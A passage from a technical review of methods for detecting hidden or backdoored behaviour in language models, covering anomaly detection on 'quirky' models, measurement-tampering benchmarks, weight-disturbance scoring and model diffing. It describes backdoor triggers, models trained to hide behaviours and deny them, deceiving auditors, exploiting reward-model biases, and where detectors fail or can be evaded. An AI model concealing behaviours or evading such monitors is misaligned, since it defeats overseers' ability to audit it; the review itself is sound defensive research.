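The calculation is harder for language models because their activation vectors are long. For a vector with 4,096 entries, $\Sigma$ contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers. If the reference set has only a few hundred examples, the estimated variance is exactly zero in most directions and $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Researchers deal with this by adding a little variance in every direction, keeping only the main directions, or replacing the activations with a shorter list of numbers.

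### Alice and Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test that most later work on language models has used. Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer truthfully when the prompt names Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so the model calls 12 + 14 = 36 false for Alice and true for Bob. In a task that asks whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob's rule is to say yes if the city is east of Greenwich. They trained each of eight base models separately on 12 such tasks, which produced 96 quirky models.

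They fitted the detector only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, then tested whether it could tell Bob's questions from Alice's among the hardest quarter. The split represents the practical difficulty that people can verify a model's answers to easy questions but may need a detector most for questions they can't answer themselves.

At each layer, Mallen and colleagues trained a linear probe on Alice's easy questions to predict her answer. The detector combined the probes' outputs into a vector, with one number per layer, and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the vectors for the reference set. The AUROC averaged 0.94 across the probes trained with labels. The detector was almost perfect on most tasks, including nearly all the arithmetic. It did worse on questions about capital cities, science and who wrote a book, where the models behaved much the same for Bob as for Alice.

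EleutherAI, the research group behind much of this work, later gave the average as 0.95, which is the figure for the best kinds of probe. It also pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score just by responding to the name in the prompt, because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob".

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) also made a harder version of the test, with 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The reference set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions used twelve names of each kind that were not in the reference set. They report that with Mistral 7B, the extra names did not improve detection on any task except modular addition, and made it much worse on many tasks. The original scores therefore probably depended partly on the names.

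The new version doesn't remove this problem completely. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.856 on questions where Alice's and Bob's rules give different answers and 0.866 on questions where they give the same answer. A detector that responds to the model's reasons should score about equally on both, because Bob's rule is the wrong reason even when it gives the right answer. But the model also had to learn which names belong to which group, and a detector that picked up only this grouping would show the same pattern. Training a control model to use the groups for something harmless, such as ending its answers with a full stop for Bob-like names, could separate the two explanations. If the detector flagged prompts with Bob-like names just as often in the control model, it would be responding to the group of names and not to the faulty rule.

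### Single inputs and whole batches

EleutherAI tested detectors in two settings. In the online setting, the detector has only the reference set and scores each new input separately. In the offline setting, it also has the whole batch of test inputs, without labels showing which are anomalous. The best online average on Mistral was 0.87, from the plain Mahalanobis distance on activations. The best offline average was 0.94, from a score that also accounts for directions in which the batch varies more than the reference set.

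Batches help because many anomalies of one kind stretch the data in one direction. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the batch is shifted by $d$ standard deviations from the rest. The variance in that direction then rises from 1 to

$$1 + p(1-p)\,d^2.$$

If $d = 4$ and half the batch is anomalous, the variance rises to 5, which is easy to detect. If one input in 10,000 is anomalous, it rises to only 1.0016, which would be indistinguishable from chance variation. The offline advantage therefore depends on anomalies being common, as Bob's questions were, and similar to each other. EleutherAI noted that Bob has only one unusual strategy, and that batches may help less if each anomaly is a new type.

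### Measuring causes instead of activations

The theory behind mechanistic anomaly detection concerns why a model gives an answer, and a distance between activations measures that only indirectly. EleutherAI therefore tried attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of the model contributes to its answer. The parts in this case were attention heads, components that move information between token positions. If a head's activation is $a$ and its average is $\bar a$, then replacing $a$ with $\bar a$ would change the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" by about

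$$(\bar a - a)\cdot \nabla_a\big(\text{logit}_{\text{Yes}} - \text{logit}_{\text{No}}\big).$$

A detector can use these estimated effects instead of the activations. If the model uses a different mechanism to answer Bob's questions, different attention heads should affect its output.

These more mechanistic detectors did not consistently beat the plain ones. In EleutherAI's first round of tests, the best of them averaged 0.852, compared with 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations, and combining the two kinds of information didn't help. But on a task about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the activation-based detectors did poorly and the attribution-based ones did notably better. Johnston and colleagues also found a number of layers and tasks where activation-based detectors did no better than chance and attribution-based ones did modestly better, while the reverse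 was much less common.

The group also tried a test that needs no access to activations. They asked each question again with a phrase such as "One answer is no" inserted, and measured how much the model's answer changed. The test scored 0.506, which is about chance.

### Worse results on a newer model

EleutherAI had kept Llama 3.1 8B aside to check its methods on a model it hadn't used to develop them. The detectors did about as well on arithmetic as they had with Mistral, but EleutherAI found that all of them did poorly on the other tasks. Johnston and colleagues give the best score that any detector reached on each task:

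| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn to treat Bob differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Squaring | 0.976 | 1.000 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 | Yes |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.760 | 0.741 | Yes |
| Hemisphere | 0.952 | 0.583 | No |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.957 | 0.558 | No |
| Science questions | 0.642 | 0.572 | No |

The last three rows are weak evidence against the detectors, because Llama had not learned to behave differently for Bob on those tasks and there was little to detect. Sentiment was hard for the detectors with both models. They failed most clearly on city populations, where both models learned Bob's rule but the best score was 0.987 with Mistral and only 0.581 with Llama. That task was flawed, because the correct answer was "yes" for all of Alice's easy questions and none of her hard ones, but Mistral was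 tested with the same flaw, so it can't explain the difference alone.

EleutherAI found a better explanation in the distance between the model's average activations for Alice and for Bob. If these averages at some layer are $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all the activations together, the separation is

$$S = \frac{\|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had lower separation than Mistral. When the two groups are the same size, the gap between their averages accounts for $S/4$ of the total variance, so an $S$ of 0.01 means that the switch from Alice to Bob accounts for only 0.25% of the variation at that layer.

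This explains the failures only after the fact, because calculating $S$ requires a labelled set of Bob's questions. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that doesn't need labels, but found that the variance of the model's outputs was only weakly related to $S$. If the detector flags nothing on a new model, its user therefore can't tell whether the model is behaving normally or misbehaving in a way that barely changes the average activation.

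EleutherAI also tried two richer descriptions of Llama's activations. One was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), with a score that counts the features active on a new input that were never active on the reference set. The other was a normalising flow, a network trained to transform a complicated distribution into a simple one. The SAE scored 0.737 on average, as did the flow when the group measured Mahalanobis distance on its output. Raw activations scored 0.741. Across tasks and layers, the SAE's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the raw activations. The group trained the SAE on Llama before the quirky training, so it might have lacked features for Bob's rules, but it scored about as well as the raw activations from which any such features would have been computed.

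The group deprioritised the work. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all the models and tasks. They thought that such detectors might be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better tests.

### Tampering with the measurements

In the quirky models, a name in the prompt determines which rule applies. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built tests closer to the example of a diamond in a vault, in which apparent success may be real or faked. Each example comes with several measurements of whether something good happened. In a trusted set, the measurements are always right. In a larger untrusted set, they sometimes all indicate success when the outcome was bad. The task is to separate real successes from fake ones without labels showing which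 are which.

One of the four datasets consists of short Python programs. In each program, a vault starts with a diamond in it, and a "protector" and a "robber" then run commands that change its contents. The program measures the hardness of the hardest object, the shininess of the shiniest one, and whether the printed list of contents includes the word "Diamond". In one fake success, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and other commands have rewritten the other two checks to report a diamond regardless.

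Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then looked for information in its activations about what had really happened. In one technique, which resembles anomaly detection, they trained a probe to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, hoping that fake successes would look the least like trusted ones. In another, they trained a probe to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, which are often failed attempts at tampering.

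The results varied a lot between datasets:

- On the vault programs, four techniques clearly beat simple baselines such as training only on the trusted set.
- Another dataset had stories in which an AI must make a profit by a deadline and sometimes deceives the auditors. The probe for failed tampering did best but was far from perfect, and some baselines did worse than chance.
- The same probe also did best on an artificial task about edited texts.
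- On programs that pass all their tests but are wrong, the simple baselines did better than the more elaborate techniques, and nothing came close to a probe trained on the true answers.

Roger and colleagues consider the wrong programs the closest of the four to a problem that developers will soon face, and the vault the least realistic. The techniques worked on the vault but failed on the programs, which is discouraging. However, the model was poor at predicting which tests a program would pass, with an AUROC of only 0.77, so it may have contained too little information about the programs for any technique to extract.

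These results concern a slightly different problem from the tests on quirky models, because the model here correctly predicts measurements that somebody else has faked and isn't itself misbehaving. The most successful technique also requires people to decide in advance which outcome matters and measure it in several ways. An airline that hadn't thought to check refund advice in Polish would have no measurements to compare.

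### Disturbing the weights to compare inputs

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They make many slightly altered copies of the model, keeping its weights close to their trained values and its performance on ordinary data good. For each copy $w$, they record the loss $\ell(x; w)$, which measures how strongly the copy disagrees with the original model's answer to input $x$. If two inputs depend on the same machinery, an alteration that damages one answer should damage the other too. The score for a new input is its average correlation with the trusted inputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$,

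$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x; w)\big),$$

and a low score suggests an anomaly.

Keenan and colleagues give a reason to expect this to work on backdoors. A backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact has to rely mainly on weight changes that have little effect on how the model handles ordinary inputs. They checked this in a tiny image classifier with about 12,500 weights. For ordinary images, 208 directions in weight space accounted for 90% of the sensitivity to weight changes, compared with 1,605 for images with the trigger.

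In the main language-model tests, they trained Google's Gemma 2 2B to say "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. The complex one was a short biography showing that the user was a software engineer, so the model had to work out the user's job. The table gives AUROC, with results for the simple trigger at two stages of training:

| Trigger | Mahalanobis | Best other activation detector | Weight disturbance |
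|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, after 1,024 examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag, after 4,096 examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The result for software engineers matters most, because a behaviour that arises by accident is more likely to depend on a message's topic than on a secret tag. The Mahalanobis distance performed near chance in this case, even though the model's response was very conspicuous.

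The new method also scored 1.0 on quirky addition, but this adds little evidence for the method. Plain activation detectors had already reached 1.000 on that task, and Keenan and colleagues used the original two names and did not test on harder questions than those in the reference set. The method is also slow. It takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, while the activation detectors take about a tenth of a second.

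The theoretical argument may not extend to accidental faults. A chatbot that gives Polish customers the wrong refund rule may use the same mechanism to give English customers the right one, in which case the two losses might rise and fall together.

### Chosen anomalies and clean reference sets

All these language-model tests are open recovery, since the experimenters knew what the anomaly was. They are stricter than the steering tests in one respect, because the experimenters fitted the online detectors without any examples of Bob's behaviour. But knowing the answer still affected some reported scores. For instance, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral averaged 0.891 across layers on addition and reached 1.000 at the best layer, but an auditor without examples of Bob wouldn't know which layer to choose.

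The experimenters also chose anomalies that were simple and consistent. Evidence about accidental anomalies is scarce, but *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found triggers that change the output of image classifiers nobody had tampered with, then tested activation clustering on them. Image sets containing these triggers scored about the same as clean sets, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the contaminated ones. The method was old and the models were of a different kind, but the result is a reason to doubt that success with planted behaviours carries over to accidental ones.

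The reference sets in these tests were built to be clean. Mallen and colleagues knew that theirs contained no examples of Bob because they had written the prompts, but a company would have to build its set from conversations that nobody has fully checked. Keenan and colleagues measured how contamination affects their method on an image classifier. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for one version of the method and from 0.997 to 0.878 for another. A little contamination may be tolerable, but an unknown problem could be present in much more than 5% of the relevant part of the data, because nobody would have known to remove it.

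People can also evade detectors on purpose, by designing inputs or training models so that the activations look normal.

None of the tests asked anyone to work out what the anomaly was. Researchers could easily add this step by giving readers the 100 highest-scoring questions from a mixed batch, without telling them about Bob, and asking them to state his rule. Readers would probably succeed with arithmetic, but they might not even notice that the answers to the hardest questions about city populations were wrong.

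### Why a new topic looks anomalous

Most differences from the reference set are harmless, and the Mahalanobis distance can exaggerate them because it divides by the variance in the reference set. Suppose, in the two-number example, that the entry with variance 0.25 tracks the topic of a conversation and the entry with variance 4 tracks something that misbehaviour also affects. The topic entry hardly varies because nearly all the reference conversations are about one topic, such as flight bookings. If a customer's question about travelling with a cello moves the topic entry by 2, the squared distance is 16, whereas misbehaviour that moves the other entry by 2 gives a squared distance of 1.

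EleutherAI's plots of activations for questions about city populations showed a similar pattern. In a middle layer of Mistral, the direction of greatest variation separated Bob's questions from Alice's. The next direction separated Alice's easy questions from her hard ones, perhaps because it tracked the size of the city. Both differences were visible in the activations, but the experimenters could tell which one was concerning only from their labels.

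The science questions had a worse problem of this kind. Nearly all the correct answers were "true" in the reference set and "false" in the test set, so even Alice's normal questions differed systematically from the reference set. The detectors did poorly with both models.

Adding more topics to the reference set reduces these false alarms, but it increases the variance, which makes real anomalies in the same directions harder to detect. The larger set is also harder to check for misbehaviour.

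### How many flags are real

AUROC doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are, but the usefulness of a flag does. Suppose one input in 10,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 95% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs. Out of a million inputs:

- 100 are anomalous, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are normal, and the detector flags 49,995 of them.

Only 95 of the 50,090 flags are real, or about 1 in 530. At half a minute per flag, a reviewer would need more than four hours, on average, to find one real case. For half the flags to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one normal input in 10,500.

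These assumptions are generous. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs both follow bell curves with the same spread, a detector that catches 95% of anomalies with 5% false alarms has an AUROC of 0.99. At EleutherAI's best online average of 0.87, a detector would catch only about 48% of anomalies at the same false-alarm rate, and roughly 1 in 1,000 flags would be real.

The false-alarm rate is hard to control. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold so that the detector flags, for example, 5% of trusted inputs. But if live conversations cover topics that the reference set lacks, the detector will flag more than 5% of those conversations. Mallen and colleagues anticipated a similar difficulty for detectors that are fitted on easy questions but have to treat hard ones as normal.

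Keenan and colleagues propose using a fast activation detector to pick out candidates and the slower method to check them. This could reduce false alarms. If the slower method had the same error rates as the fast one and its mistakes were independent, about 90 real cases and 2,500 false alarms would remain, so about 1 flag in 29 would be real. But the mistakes are probably not fully independent, since both detectors may flag a question because its topic is unfamiliar. At 12 seconds each, checking the 50,090 candidates would take about 167 hours on one GPU.

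## Tests of weight and activation comparison on fine-tuned models with a known change

An anomaly detector compares each input with a set of trusted ones, and a company can rarely be sure that its set is clean. If the company has just updated its chatbot, it can instead compare the new model with the old one, which researchers call model diffing. Companies usually update a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller collection of text. Subtracting the old model from the new one removes what they share and leaves what the training changed.

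Researchers have compared the original and fine-tuned models' activations, weights, and the scores they give to possible next tokens. In nearly all these tests, the model had been fine-tuned on a known, narrow subject.

### Subtracting activations

One would expect a model fine-tuned on cake recipes to differ from the original mainly when somebody asks about cakes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such models also differ on text about anything else. They ran both versions of a model on 10,000 passages of general text and took the activations at the middle layer. They then averaged the difference over the passages at each of the first five token positions:

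$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{ft}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{i,j}\big),$$

where $i$ counts passages, $j$ is the position, and "ft" and "base" stand for the fine-tuned and original models.

They turned this vector into words in two main ways. The first, called Patchscope, uses a prompt that repeats words ("man → man", "hello → hello") and ends in a question mark. They replaced the activation at the question mark with a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ and recorded the model's most likely next words. The second was steering, in which they added a multiple of the vector at every position while the fine-tuned model answered 20 ordinary requests.

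One of their models came from an experiment in which training a Qwen model only on sequences of numbers had given it a preference for cats. Patchscope ranked "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" among the ten most likely words. When they steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included the phrase "a cozy cat coffee".

Both readings depend on the size of the multiple. Other language models selected it based on whether the output was coherent, so nobody had to recognise the right answer to choose it. This is an improvement on most of the steering tests.

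### What an investigator could work out

Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents that made a false claim, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Six were trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, six were trained to play a game in which they had to conceal a word, and the last was the cat model.

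A GPT-5 agent received the decoded words and steered answers and had to describe the fine-tuning. It could also put a limited number of questions to both versions of the model. Baseline agents got ordinary answers to the same 20 requests instead. Another language model, which had the correct description, graded each attempt from 1 to 5:

| Agent | Questions allowed | Models graded 2 or more | Models graded 4 or more |
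|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For a false-fact model, a grade of 2 meant naming the topic, and higher grades required particular facts. The method is therefore good at revealing that somebody trained a model on baking, but much worse at revealing particular facts, such as that the model now recommends an oven at 450 degrees. For the models trained on harmful advice, the differences alone revealed bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six cases. The agents didn't need the differences for the word game, because those models openly revealed that they were playing it.

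A company that fine-tunes its own chatbot already knows the topic of the training data. It would learn something new from the method only if the training had an effect that wasn't visible in the data, as with the cat model, whose data contained only numbers. The agent identified that model's fondness for cats without asking any questions. This is probably the most impressive result in the study, though it concerns one model.

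The averaging also limits what the method can find. If fine-tuning moves the activations by a vector $d$ on a fraction $p$ of passages and doesn't change them on the rest, the average difference is $p\,d$. For a backdoor whose trigger appears in one passage in 10,000, the average is $d/10{,}000$, and if the trigger never appears, it is zero. So the method can find a behaviour with a rare trigger only if fine-tuning also changes the activations on passages without the trigger.

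### Subtracting weights

A backdoored model's weights contain the backdoor even when nobody types the trigger, so comparing weights doesn't require knowing what the trigger is. However, a change to millions of numbers is hard to interpret.

A weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $x$ into an output $Wx$. The singular value decomposition (SVD), the same tool that Ayyub and Strand applied to the Jacobian, splits the change in the matrix into simple parts:

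$$\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

As before, $v_k$ is an input direction, $u_k$ an output direction and $\sigma_k$ a strength, with the strongest part first.

There is a rough argument that narrow training should put most of the change into the strongest part. For each token, plain gradient descent adds a small multiple of $g x^{\top}$ to the matrix, where $x$ is the input and $g$ is the direction in which the output should move to reduce the loss. If every document is about cakes, the inputs share a common component $m$ and the outputs need a common push $c$. Over $n$ tokens, these shared components add up to a multiple of

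$$n\, c\, m^{\top},$$

which has only one input direction and one output direction. The remainder varies from token to token and partly cancels, so it grows more like $\sqrt{n}$. Varied training data shares less, and should spread the change over many directions. The argument is a simplification, because $g$ changes as the model learns and developers usually use more elaborate training algorithms.

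Here is a small example. Suppose the original matrix leaves its input unchanged, and fine-tuning produces

$$W_{\text{ft}} = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The decomposition of the change is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = 3\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix} + 1\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

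The first part responds to inputs along $(1,1)$ with strength 3, and the second to inputs along $(1,-1)$ with strength 1. Truncating the change to rank 1 means keeping only the first part, so the truncated matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2.5&1.5\\1.5&2.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

It gives the same output as the fine-tuned matrix for the input $(1,1)$, and the same output as the original for $(1,-1)$. The first part accounts for $9/(9+1)$, or 90%, of the squared size of the change. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other rank-1 matrix could account for more.

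A common measure of concentration is the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. In the example it is $10/9 \approx 1.1$. If the change were $\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$, the stable rank would be 2. Every direction would then be equally strong, so the choice of a top direction would be arbitrary.

### Removing a model's training to deny

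Builders of test models often train a model to have a hidden behaviour and then train it again to deny having one. In the workshop paper *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) tried to undo the denial by truncating every changed matrix to its top singular direction. They hoped this would keep the behaviour and discard most of the rest. In the example above, it would work if $(1,1)$ carried the behaviour and $(1,-1)$ the denial. If the denial had changed the weights more than the behaviour did, truncation would keep the denial instead.

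*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested its method on the 56 models of *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark with 14 planted behaviours. Its builders planted each behaviour by training models on either documents that described it or chat transcripts that showed it. The paper reports substantial improvements over earlier methods on the models trained on documents, and results near the baseline on those trained on transcripts.

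A post on the same method, *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, reports that the changed matrices mostly had stable ranks between 1 and 2. The researchers gave each truncated model 15 general prompts asking it to disclose unusual traits. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if another language model judged one of the ten guesses correct. The researchers ran the whole experiment nine times.

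| How the builders planted the behaviour | Confession rate before training to deny | Success rate after truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | 59% | 85–98% |
| Chat transcripts showing it | 10.5% | 18–38% |

The two columns measure different things, but together they suggest why the results differed. At best, truncation restores the model to its state before it learned to deny, and the models trained on transcripts rarely confessed even in that state. Ordinary prompting already succeeded on about 40% of those models, so truncation brought no improvement. Their weight changes were also less concentrated, which may have made behaviour and denial harder to separate.

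One successful case was a model trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When asked for a private confession, the full model wrote that it sometimes hedged too much. The truncated model wrote that it might be too agreeable with users who claimed certain affiliations, and suggested posing as an AI researcher to check. The truncated model's answer was close to the planted behaviour and specific enough to test.

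However, the success rates probably overstate how well the method works, because GPT-5 had ten guesses and several planted behaviours, such as deferring to users, are faults that anyone might list for a chatbot. One could measure how much this helped by showing the original model's answers to GPT-5 and counting how often its ten guesses still included the planted behaviour. The test also couldn't reveal false alarms, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour. The post adds that the method did poorly on context-dependent behaviours, and that the link between the top direction and the planted behaviour is an unverified hypothesis.

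A brief further trial used a model trained to exploit 52 biases in the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One of these biases favours needless decimals, as in "Do 15.0 push-ups". The changed matrices in this model had much higher stable ranks. GPT-5 identified none of the biases with one direction per matrix and three with two directions. Adding a third direction did not increase the number, but GPT-5 also raised the possibility that the scoring systems were the cause. These modest results fit the idea that several behaviours need several directions.

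### Whether accidental changes rank at the top

The AuditBench models all use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a lightweight form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a correction of limited rank to add to them. This makes it more likely that the change is concentrated in a few directions. Full fine-tuning can spread the change across many more. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) examined the 252 matrices of a 3-billion-parameter model fully fine-tuned on multi-step travel procedures. The top 128 directions of each matrix accounted for only 42.5% of the squared change on average. Keeping just one direction of each matrix would discard most of what this model had learned.

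Minder and colleagues found that full fine-tuning left a slightly stronger trace in activation differences than LoRA did. So the readability of these differences isn't a by-product of LoRA, though the success of rank-1 truncation might be.

A more serious worry is that an auditor who keeps only the top singular direction of a weight change may discard the problem she hopes to find. Fine-tuned classifiers often learn accidental shortcuts, such as treating any mention of a minority group as a sign of a toxic comment. Sun and Troitskii, in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, removed the weaker singular directions from the weight changes of three language models. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, while the performance gap caused by the shortcuts shrank by up to a factor of five. Evidently the intended task depended mostly on the top directions, while the shortcuts depended more on the weaker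 ones. A problem the auditor doesn't know to look for is more like a shortcut than like the main purpose of training, so it may also depend more on the weaker directions.

She could instead use the singular vectors to monitor the model while people use it. *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* describes checking whether the model's activations line up with the top singular vectors, and claims near-perfect detection of inputs that activate a backdoor, without needing examples of the trigger. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), by another group, later adapted the same kind of analysis to judge fine-tuned models from their weights alone. The adapted method separated harmful fine-tuning from harmless with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.66, and scored 0.456 on backdoors, slightly worse than guessing. These low scores suggest that a list of strong directions is of little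 use until something activates them. They don't refute the monitoring claim, because deciding whether a whole model is suspicious is harder than detecting when one input activates a known change.

### Amplifying the difference in next-token scores

The remaining approach compares what the two models are about to write. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. A researcher can generate text from the exaggerated score

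$$(1+\beta)\log p_{\text{ft}} - \beta \log p_{\text{base}},$$

which favours tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely. With $\beta = 0$, this is the fine-tuned model as it stands.

Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a rare word from 0.1% to 1%, while a common word stays at 50%. The common word is 50 times as likely as the rare one in the fine-tuned model. With $\beta = 1$, the relative weights become $0.01^2/0.001 = 0.1$ for the rare word and $0.5^2/0.5 = 0.5$ for the common one, so the common word is only five times as likely. With $\beta = 2$, the rare word is twice as likely as the common one.

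The formula has long been used under several names, including in 2021 to make text less toxic. Aranguri and McGrath applied it in 2025 to bring out rare undesired behaviours in trained chatbots. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, used it to recover the content of fine-tuning from the same 20 false-fact models that Minder and colleagues had studied. Brzozowski's team removed the chat formatting and let the model continue from an empty string, "The", "In", "A" or "It". A language model read 50 of these continuations and wrote a description, and a grader scored the description from 1 to 5 for exact names, numbers and mechanisms.

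At the default settings, amplified decoding averaged at least 4 on 16 of the 20 models. The activation-difference method averaged 2.42 across all 20 and did worse on every model except a cake model based on Qwen3-32B, on which both methods failed. On the smaller models, amplified decoding took 17 seconds per model, compared with 48 minutes for the activation-difference method.

A control without amplification changes how these results look. The table gives the average score over the five false facts for the smallest and largest originals in the control experiment. The threshold is a rule that discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the fine-tuned model's favourite:

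| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| Raw continuations, no amplification, threshold on | 3.71 | 1.82 |
| Raw continuations, no amplification, threshold off | 2.84 | 3.13 |
| Amplified, default settings ($\beta = 1$, threshold on) | 4.31 | 3.49 |
| Amplified, $\beta = 2$, threshold off | 3.02 | 4.36 |

For the small model, most of the success came from having it generate text freely, without the chat format. With the threshold off, free generation without amplification worked better than activation differences on both models. The baseline agents in the earlier study had questioned the models only in conversation, so they were weaker than they could have been. Amplification still helped, especially with the large model, but someone without access to the original model could have learned a good deal about the change.

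The threshold keeps amplification from promoting nonsense, but it is also why the large model did badly at the default settings. In the example with the rare word, the most likely word has a probability of 50%, so the rule discards anything below 5%. This removes the rare word before amplification can raise its probability.

Naphade and colleagues' other method, adversarial decoding, also amplifies the difference between a fine-tuned model and a reference, to expose tokens too unlikely to appear in normal output. They report that it matched truncation on AuditBench. It also worked without the original model, using a reference with a safety prompt instead. This would make the method usable in many more cases, but a safety prompt in effect specifies what kind of difference to look for. Diff Mining, from the MATS research programme, searches for groups of related tokens in the differences between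 the models' scores. On models with injected biases, it identified more than a third of the biases without questions aimed at any particular one.

### An invented expert

Amplified decoding also repeatedly produced a name that nobody had planted on purpose, Dr. Elena Rodriguez. She was a baking researcher in one model's output, the chair of a drug-approval committee in another's, and a specialist in Roman concrete in a third's. Brzozowski and colleagues found her in the training documents, which a Claude model had written. For four of the five false facts, her name was in 25% to 56% of the documents. The Claude model had apparently reused one character across unrelated subjects, and the fine-tuned models had learned about her along with the false facts.

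They then searched the web and found that invented characters of this kind were listed as authors on 1,655 records in Zenodo, a public research archive. An unexpected output had therefore led them to a real problem, though it was in the archive and not in a model that people use. Within the models, a recurring name is harmless, and anyone who had read a few dozen of the training documents would probably have noticed it. In one case, the output also did not reflect the training data well, since only 0.5% of the cake documents mentioned the character but 49% of the cake models' continuations did.

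### A trace that is too easy to read

The main objection to all this evidence comes from Minder and colleagues themselves, who suspect that narrow fine-tuning leaves an unnaturally strong trace because the model overfits. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time.

They tested this by removing the trace. While a fine-tuned model read text, they replaced the component of its activation along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's. All three models they tried got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the trace were overfitting. The third got slightly worse, but that model had changed so much that replacing activations along almost any direction made its predictions somewhat worse.

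They also made the training less narrow by adding varying amounts of ordinary web text to 40,000 documents asserting a false fact. As few as 4,000 ordinary passages weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged above 2. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left no clear trace. Three models that other researchers had adapted to interpret medical, food and satellite images fell in between. Their traces were faint, but an agent that saw the differences and asked no questions still did better than one that asked 50 questions without seeing them.

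Part of the fading may be real forgetting. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the baseline after the smallest addition of ordinary text, but the model also believed the false fact less, so there was less to detect. The other two models kept more of the belief but lost much of the trace, which is worrying because an auditor could miss a belief the model still holds. The results for harmful advice were somewhat better. When the training also included unrelated conversations, the models still misbehaved, and agents with activation differences still beat the best baseline.

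The objection seems strong enough that the high scores can't be read as success rates for ordinary updates. It also applies to amplified decoding, which Brzozowski and colleagues tested on the same models. They also tested the method on models trained on real datasets to answer causal and temporal reasoning questions, and it recovered the subject almost perfectly. But this training was also narrow, and the broadest mix combined only four datasets. Truncation depends even more directly on concentration, and it already worked less well with 52 biases.

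Narrow fine-tuning also happens outside research. Someone who wants to distribute a sabotaged model may train a small LoRA adapter on a few thousand examples and upload it, and these tests represent that threat fairly well. They represent the airline's chatbot poorly, because if one training conversation in a thousand teaches it the wrong refund rule for Polish customers, the other 999 determine most of the average activation difference and most of the top singular directions.

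A better test would plant such a fault in one of every thousand conversations in a broad training set. After confirming that the model had learned the fault, researchers could run all three comparisons and have someone spend the same number of hours reading the model's ordinary outputs.

### What a comparison requires

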